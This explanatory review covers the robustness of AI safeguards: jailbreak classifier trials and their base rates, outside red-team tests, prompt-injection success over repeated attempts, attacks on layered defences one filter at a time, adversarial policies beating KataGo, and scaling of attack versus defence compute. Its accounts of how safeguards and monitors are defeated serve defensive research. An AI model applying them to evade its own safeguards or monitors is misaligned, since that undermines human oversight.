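Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping refusals of harmless requests within set limits. One limit was that the classifiers could raise the refusal rate on a set of ordinary conversations by at most half a percentage point. Even within that limit, most of the requests the classifiers flag are harmless when misuse is rare.

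Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier flags 95% of harmful requests (its *recall*) and 0.5% of harmless ones. A million requests then include 100 harmful ones, of which the classifier flags 95. It also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so only 1.9% of its flags are correct. If π is the share of requests that are harmful, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of correct flags is

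π*r*/(π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

Perfect recall would raise the share of flags that are correct to only 2.0%. For half of them to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

The assumed rate of misuse is realistic for some categories. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns by GPT-5.6 Sol would count as harassment violations. It warns that automatic labels may be imprecise for such rare behaviour.

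A cascade, in which a second classifier checks only the requests flagged by the first, reduces false alarms because the second classifier receives a much higher proportion of harmful requests. If the first classifier flags 95 of 100 harmful requests along with 5,000 harmless ones, and the second flags 95% of the harmful requests it receives and 1% of the harmless ones, about 90 harmful and 50 harmless requests remain, so 64% of the final flags are correct. Overall recall falls from 95% to 90% because both classifiers must flag a harmful request. A real second classifier would probably do worse, because the harmless requests that reach it are those that resemble harmful ones.

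Missed cases are much harder to count than false alarms. The single classifier in the example misses five harmful requests per million, so a developer who read 100,000 randomly chosen unflagged requests would find, on average, only 0.5 missed cases. Developers therefore estimate recall from collections of known jailbreaks, which can't include methods nobody has reported.

### Anthropic's trials

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarded by classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained a method that got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to offer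 to the public.

In an automated test, a later version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It required 23.7% more computation and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That increase, about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, wasn't statistically significant. The 4,720 hours of attacks were on the prototype, so they are only weak evidence of how well this version resists jailbreaks.

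Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a public trial in which 339 people spent a total of about 3,700 hours trying to get a model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Cunningham and colleagues tested four classifier designs against paid attackers. In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The costs listed cover only the classifiers.

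| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Cost relative to previous design | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design, separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

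The last design withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust of the four, but the vulnerability counts are too small to confirm that. At the previous design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the two-stage cascade's rate, the average would be 1.7, so finding a single vulnerability in the last design is no evidence that it improves on the cascade. The classifiers also guarded different models, and the questions and payments changed between trials.

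The saving in compute is far too large to be chance, though newer models and better software account for part of it. Refusals fell by only about a third, less than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the previous design had a rate of only 0.073%.

### Tests by outside groups and developers

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025, the institute's testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had examined, though the effort required varied widely. For two leading systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to break the first and more than 7 hours to break the second, both on requests about biological misuse. Biology is among the best-defended subjects, and the testers often found it much easier to get harmful answers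 on other subjects from the same model.

The institute's later test of GPT-5.5 had a similar result. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the testers developed a universal jailbreak for harmful cybersecurity requests in six hours. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

In July 2026, FAR.AI compared four models by running 1,500 attacks on each, built from publicly documented techniques. According to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of more than $14,200 per model. FAR.AI calls resistance to these attacks a minimum standard, since a determined attacker can also invent new techniques.

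OpenAI's system cards report that the company used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks before releasing GPT-5.6. Its cybersecurity safeguards for Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. OpenAI admits that these safeguards can also obstruct harmless users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

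The jailbreak scores in that card and in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) are for the model without the production classifiers, so they measure only one layer of protection. Developers also choose which results to publish. Sharma and colleagues reasonably left out some details of their method to protect the system, but when a developer reports no weakness, readers can't tell whether there is none or it was withheld.

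### Repeated attempts, query limits and patches

Repeated attempts can defeat even a safeguard that rarely fails. OpenAI tested its models against *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once against Sol and a 19% chance against Astra. With 1,000 attempts, the chance against Astra would be 88%. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, which summarises the International AI Safety Report, puts the success rate of prompt injection at about 50% within ten attempts.

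Users still have a harder time finding weaknesses than a policy trained against a monitor does. The training algorithm receives a score for every output and can keep going after failures. A user may learn only that the system blocked a request, and each blocked request leaves a record. The developer can limit the number of requests, review and suspend accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifiers, and fix a weakness once someone notices it.

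Reviewing accounts also reduces the base-rate problem. With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, a harmless user who sends 100 requests has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of receiving five or more flags, if the flags are independent. With 95% recall, someone who sends 20 harmful requests would receive about 19 flags. In practice, false flags cluster. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers caused a more noticeable increase in refusals on harmless chemistry questions, so a chemistry student could easily receive five flags. An attacker whose method usually evades the classifiers might receive none.

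OpenAI's automated systems search across conversations for patterns that no single message would reveal. OpenAI also trained Astra to be more cautious with users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

Anthropic's public trial left out most of these advantages. The company didn't change the classifiers during the week, and an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough to count. Someone trying to make a weapon would have no such grader and would have to test the instructions in practice. The single universal jailbreak shows that the classifiers could fail, but it probably overstates how easily an ordinary criminal could have exploited the failure.

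In 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to published defences for language models and defeated most of them. Those defences stayed fixed, whereas a company can respond to an attack it detects. OpenAI says it reproduces and fixes reported jailbreaks, tests the fixes, and checks new models against jailbreaks found in earlier tests. Patching can't help with jailbreaks the developer never hears about. It also doesn't work for models whose weights are public, because users can run an old copy and switch off the classifiers. The Institute found such models particularly hard to safeguard.

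### When layers multiply protection

When any of several layers can block a request, adding layers helps much more if they miss different attacks. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. But if half of each layer's misses are attacks that fool every layer, just over 5% get through, and adding more layers with the same weakness cannot bring that below 5%. False positives also accumulate, so three layers that each refuse 0.5% of harmless requests could together refuse up to 1.5%.

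A cascade blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it, so an attacker needs to fool only one. Developers compensate by making the first stage very sensitive. In Cunningham's final design, the first-stage probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system refused fewer than one in a hundred of those exchanges.

Sharma and colleagues tested layers of defense on a sample of prompts from their first trial. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against the safety-trained model alone. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The rate was only 16% even for a model without safety training, probably because many attackers had changed the meaning of the question to get past the classifiers.

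To find layers with different weaknesses, Cunningham and colleagues compared how classifiers ranked about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. The probe and a separate classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers did. Averaging the scores of the probe and the separate classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging those of two separate classifiers, and used less compute. But the probe and the classifiers were trained on the same synthetic conversations, so a kind of misuse missing from those data could get past all of them. Ensembles of reward models have the same limitation when their members share training data.

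Attackers can also undermine independence by designing a prompt for all the layers together. Suppose getting past each of two layers takes 1,000 attempts on average. If the attacker learns only whether the whole system blocked the request, getting past both takes about a million attempts. If the response reveals which layer blocked it, the attacker can work on one layer at a time, and a few thousand attempts may be enough. Help Net Security reports tests in which layered protections failed when attackers targeted each filter in sequence. A developer can make this harder by giving the same refusal whichever layer blocked the request.

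Some failures occur outside the classifiers. In the first Anthropic trial, a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, which made one report initially look like a universal jailbreak.

### Red-team effort as a measure

Testing a system by attacking it is called *red-teaming*, and developers often report how long the attackers worked. If the attackers find nothing, those hours are only a lower bound on the effort needed to break the system, and only for people with similar skills, tools and incentives. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in its first trial, or about $20 per estimated hour, and a government or well-funded criminal group could offer far more.

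Tests of Cunningham's two-stage cascade show how much a safeguard's apparent strength depends on who attacks it. Cunningham and colleagues report that paid participants made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak, but that expert attackers outside that programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Hours of testing also aren't equivalent across tests. The trial of Cunningham's final design recorded 198,000 attempts in 1,736 hours, or almost two a minute, which suggests that software sent many of them. When the UK institute tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI provided prototypes, showed the testers the safety monitor's reasoning and switched off some protections so they could examine others separately. An outsider would probably need longer to find the same weakness, so the institute's hours can't be compared directly with those of the participants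 in Anthropic's public trial.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed a common scale for jailbreaks that enable cyberattacks. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* in Tom's Hardware, the draft gives each jailbreak up to three points for the capability it provides, the range of tasks it covers, and how easy it is to use and to discover. The group is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then. A shared scale would make reports of successful attacks easier to compare, but it wouldn't cover jailbreaks that nobody has found or reported.

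## Whether larger and more capable systems are harder to exploit

The UK AI Security Institute's expert needed far longer to break the newer of two leading systems. The newer system may simply have had better safeguards, so the difference doesn't show that developers can expect robustness to improve as their models become more capable. Other researchers have tested the effect of capability more directly, by attacking programs that far surpass people at their task and by comparing models of different sizes from the same family.

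### A superhuman Go program

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Several features of the game and of Go programs should favour a defender. An attacker can only make legal moves. The game is zero-sum (one player's gain is the other's loss), so the whole task is to resist an opponent who looks for weaknesses. Go programs learn mainly by self-play, in which any weakness a program finds in its own play loses it games. They also search through possible continuations before each move, which can correct errors in the neural network's initial output.

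Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opponent on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights.

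Training the opponent took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The opponent then won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million steps per move, which take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

The opponent that beats KataGo is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs. It wins by capturing a large ring-shaped group of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until just before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. Years of self-play and public use had not exposed this error.

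### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such a ring. By May 2023 the original opponent won none of 50 games against a version that used only 32 search steps. After further training against the repaired program, however, the opponent won 47% of games even when the program used 4,096 steps. Wang and colleagues note that each point of win rate took more compute than it had against the unrepaired program.

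Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. The first was KataGo's own continued training on hand-made positions. The second ran for nine rounds, each of which trained an opponent against the current program and then trained the program against that opponent. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer. Convolution was a plausible cause of the weakness because a ring of stones can stretch across much of the board.

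The table shows how different opponents, each trained or retrained to beat the repaired program, fared against it.

| Repaired program | Its search steps per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
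| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from an opponent that was trained with 6% of KataGo's training compute and found a different weakness, unrelated to rings. Most of the other successful attacks were variations on the ring, which people can easily learn to counter. The transformer even lost 2.5% of games, at 512 steps, to the original opponent, which had never played against it. Convolution therefore isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program plays only against itself and may never have to learn how to judge a ring.

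The repairs did make attacks harder. The opponent that won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 steps won only 4% at 4,096 steps. The program also beat nearly all the earlier opponents it had trained against. Defending against these known attacks took relatively little compute, since the attacks in the nine-round procedure used 18 times as much as the defence. If KataGo's original training is included, however, the last opponent used only 26% as much compute as the program it faced. Tseng and colleagues think a fully robust Go program may be possible if researchers find ways to generate many varied attacks with less compute.

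### Scaling laws for robust image classifiers

Go programs train mostly on ordinary games. Image classifiers can train entirely on attacked pictures, so they give a better test of what scale achieves when robustness is the goal. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million computer-generated pictures in the style of CIFAR-10. For pictures of a given quality, one of their formulas for the loss under adversarial training is

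*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training pictures. The researchers fitted the other quantities to their results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both.

The formulas helped in choosing better combinations of network and dataset size. The best resulting network reached a robust accuracy of 73.71% at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, about 3 points above the previous record. The formulas also predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 modern GPUs. That is roughly a billion times the compute used for the best network, so the estimate extrapolates far beyond the data.

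Part of the ceiling may come from the test itself. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the best network. They judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object, some of which clearly showed a different one. The usual budget therefore doesn't always preserve the correct label, at least when the attack targets a robust network. If people got all the remaining test pictures right, they would average 90.46% accuracy, close to the predicted ceiling. Without the 727 invalid pictures, they would average 96.46%, compared with 79.49% for the network.

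This leaves a 17-point gap on pictures that still fit their labels. The comparison probably overstates people's advantage, because the attacks targeted the network and nobody searched for changes that would fool the human judges. The sample was also very small, with only three judges, all from the research team.

Progress since then has been slow, as the formula predicts. The CIFAR-10 leader in July 2026 was less than 2 points ahead of Bartoldson's best network. Scale brought a larger gain on ImageNet. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 network with about a billion parameters that reached 71% at a budget of 4/255, more than 10 points above earlier work. That network also depended on adversarial training.

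### Size and adversarial training in language models

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned language models of 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters into classifiers and attacked them. Without adversarial training, the effect of size depended on the task. When the models judged whether film reviews were positive, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest in the same family. For spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the models compared the lengths of two words.

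Other evidence on size alone is just as mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews earlier studies, including one in which larger models trained with RLHF were harder to attack, one that found no relation to size between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and one in which a certain kind of attack needed less effort against larger models. All three results are consistent with the law of robustness, under which size is necessary but not sufficient for a smooth fit.

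Adversarial training had a much more reliable effect. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, it cut attack success on several tasks from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given attack success rate but more total compute, because each round used more. They were also more robust when a later attack differed slightly from those in training. When the attack differed more, no model of any size was reliably protected.

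### More computation at answering time

A developer can also let a finished model reason for longer before it answers. Zaremba and colleagues tested this on two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without any adversarial training for the tasks. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring an attacker's passage. In another, it looked up an answer on a website containing an attacker's instructions. Longer reasoning made attacks less successful, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. Longer reasoning also usually improves ordinary accuracy, which adversarial training often reduces.

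The benefit of more reasoning was clearest where the rules were unambiguous. Attackers seeking harmful information could often word a request so that the policy didn't clearly forbid an answer, and more reasoning didn't resolve that ambiguity. More reasoning also helped little with adversarial images. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that attack success in OpenAI's image test started at 46% and levelled off at 39%.

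McDonald and colleagues suggest that a model can use extra reasoning only if it perceives the attacked input well enough to follow the instructions it was given. They compared three models that read images and text, each with a different amount of adversarial training. They told each model to ignore the text in an image, then measured how far an attack was from forcing a chosen answer. On their scale, where higher means safer, the instruction raised the most robust model's score from 12.4 to 21.1. The middle model's score barely changed, from 7.0 to 7.2, and the attack on the least robust model succeeded despite the instruction. In another test, a 20-billion-parameter model benefited more from longer reasoning after its image-reading component had adversarial training.

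Wu and Xiang (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that longer reasoning also makes smaller open models more robust, provided the attacker can't see it. When the attacker could see the reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. One likely reason is that it gives the model more chances to write down what the attacker wants, even if it finally refuses.

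KataGo's search is an older way to use computation while answering. Increasing the search about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 to 10 million steps per move, reduced the attacker's win rate only from 97% to 72%.

### The costs of attack and defence

Since both sides can spend more, a success rate at one budget doesn't show which side is gaining. *Attack compute* is the computation an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. *Defence compute* is what the developer spends on making the system resist, for example through adversarial training. If *D* is the defence compute, the attack compute needed for a fixed success rate can often be approximated by

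*A* = *k* · *D*^*s*.

On a graph with logarithmic axes, *s* is the slope of the line. With *s* = 1, doubling the defence compute doubles the attack compute needed, so the success rate stays the same if both sides double their compute. With *s* = 0.5, the developer must quadruple the defence compute to double the attack compute needed, so defence compute has to grow faster than attack compute to keep the success rate constant.

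Howe and colleagues found slopes below 1 for every model size they studied, which favours the attacker. But larger models also had a higher *k*. Suppose the slope *s* is 0.5 and a developer quadruples the defence compute while moving to a model with three times the *k*. An attack then needs six times as much compute, which is more than the fourfold increase in defence compute. If this trend continued beyond the models studied, which had at most about 12 billion parameters, attacks on sufficiently large models would eventually need more compute than the defence.

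Canale reanalysed the same data and found that the defence compute needed to keep attack success below 10% grew as *N*^0.60, where *N* is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large needed about four times as much defence compute, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 6 times. Pretraining compute grew about tenfold for the same increase in size, so defence took a smaller share of total compute in larger models. The result depends on a fixed test, whereas real attackers may spend more on attacking more valuable systems. Canale makes no claim about frontier models.

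In *Risk Under Pressure* (June 2026), Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues proposed that tests of language models report risk against attack compute. Most tests give the success rate after a fixed number of attempts, but an attempt can take far more computation with one method than with another. They adapt the *work factor* from computer security, which is the effort needed to break a system. They plot success against the average number of operations spent per harmful request, and summarise the curve by the compute at which half the requests succeed. The table compares two Qwen2.5 models, with compute in trillions of operations.

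| Type of attack | Compute for 50% success, 0.5 billion parameters | Compute for 50% success, 7 billion parameters | Success within ten attempts, smaller and larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search guided by the model's gradient | 20.0 | 399.7 | 99% and 73% |
| Rewriting by a second model | 15.5 | 38.9 | 99% and 97% |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 99% and 94% |

The compute needed for the gradient-guided attack rose twentyfold, but much of that increase comes from running a model 14 times as large. A sensible attacker would also choose the method that needs the least compute, and the compute for that method rose only 2.8-fold. One of the GPUs in Bartoldson's estimate could perform even 400 trillion operations in about one second.

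More training didn't always increase the computation needed for an attack either. For Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, the template attack needed 52.4 trillion operations after the first stage of training on instructions, and 25.7 trillion after two further stages. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested only open models of up to 8 billion parameters, and their measure leaves out the human effort of inventing an attack. The measure would still show whether a safeguard makes attacks require more computation or only blocks the methods tested.

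When a policy trains against a reward model, the developer provides the resources for both attack and defense. Each additional step of reinforcement learning adds to the search for the reward model's errors, so a developer who scales up training without improving the reward model strengthens the attack. In Gao's comparison of two policies, policy size seemed to matter little.

### Too little competence, or a lasting gap

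*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* considers two explanations for such results. The first is that current systems are exploitable because they are less competent than their average performance suggests. KataGo beats professionals but misjudges positions that require careful counting, and a system with real understanding might not have such gaps. The second is that worst-case performance lags behind average performance at every level of capability. Training mainly rewards good results on common inputs, so an error that ordinary inputs almost never reveal can persist indefinitely. If robustness also reduces accuracy, the most capable system at any given time may be one whose developers gave up some robustness.

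The Go results rule out the simplest form of the first reading, that superhuman skill at a task is enough to make a system robust at it. They don't show that a more general system would fail in the same way. A system that could reason about the game in words might work out that the ring was in danger, as a beginner can after one explanation. The experiments with longer reasoning give this view some support, since the models weren't specially trained against the attacks. But the first reading is hard to refute if every successful attack counts as proof that the system wasn't yet competent, so testing it requires a measure of competence that doesn't depend on the attacks.

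The second reading fits the image and Go results better, although further training made attacks harder in both cases. The gap could still shrink under this reading, and human vision suggests that a much smaller gap is possible. According to the article, a solution is unlikely before transformative AI. That position is closer to the second reading, but it doesn't treat the gap as permanent.

Researchers can't easily tell from recent commercial models whether greater capability or better safeguards make a system harder to exploit, because developers improve both together. In OpenAI's tests, for example, GPT-6 Astra resisted prompt injection better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the results don't separate the effect of general progress from that of training against such attacks. A clearer test would vary capability, keep safety training fixed, and use new attacks designed for each model.

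The Go results also suggest that a monitor much more capable than the system it watches could still be exploited. KataGo lost to a far weaker player because that player had trained specifically on KataGo's mistakes.
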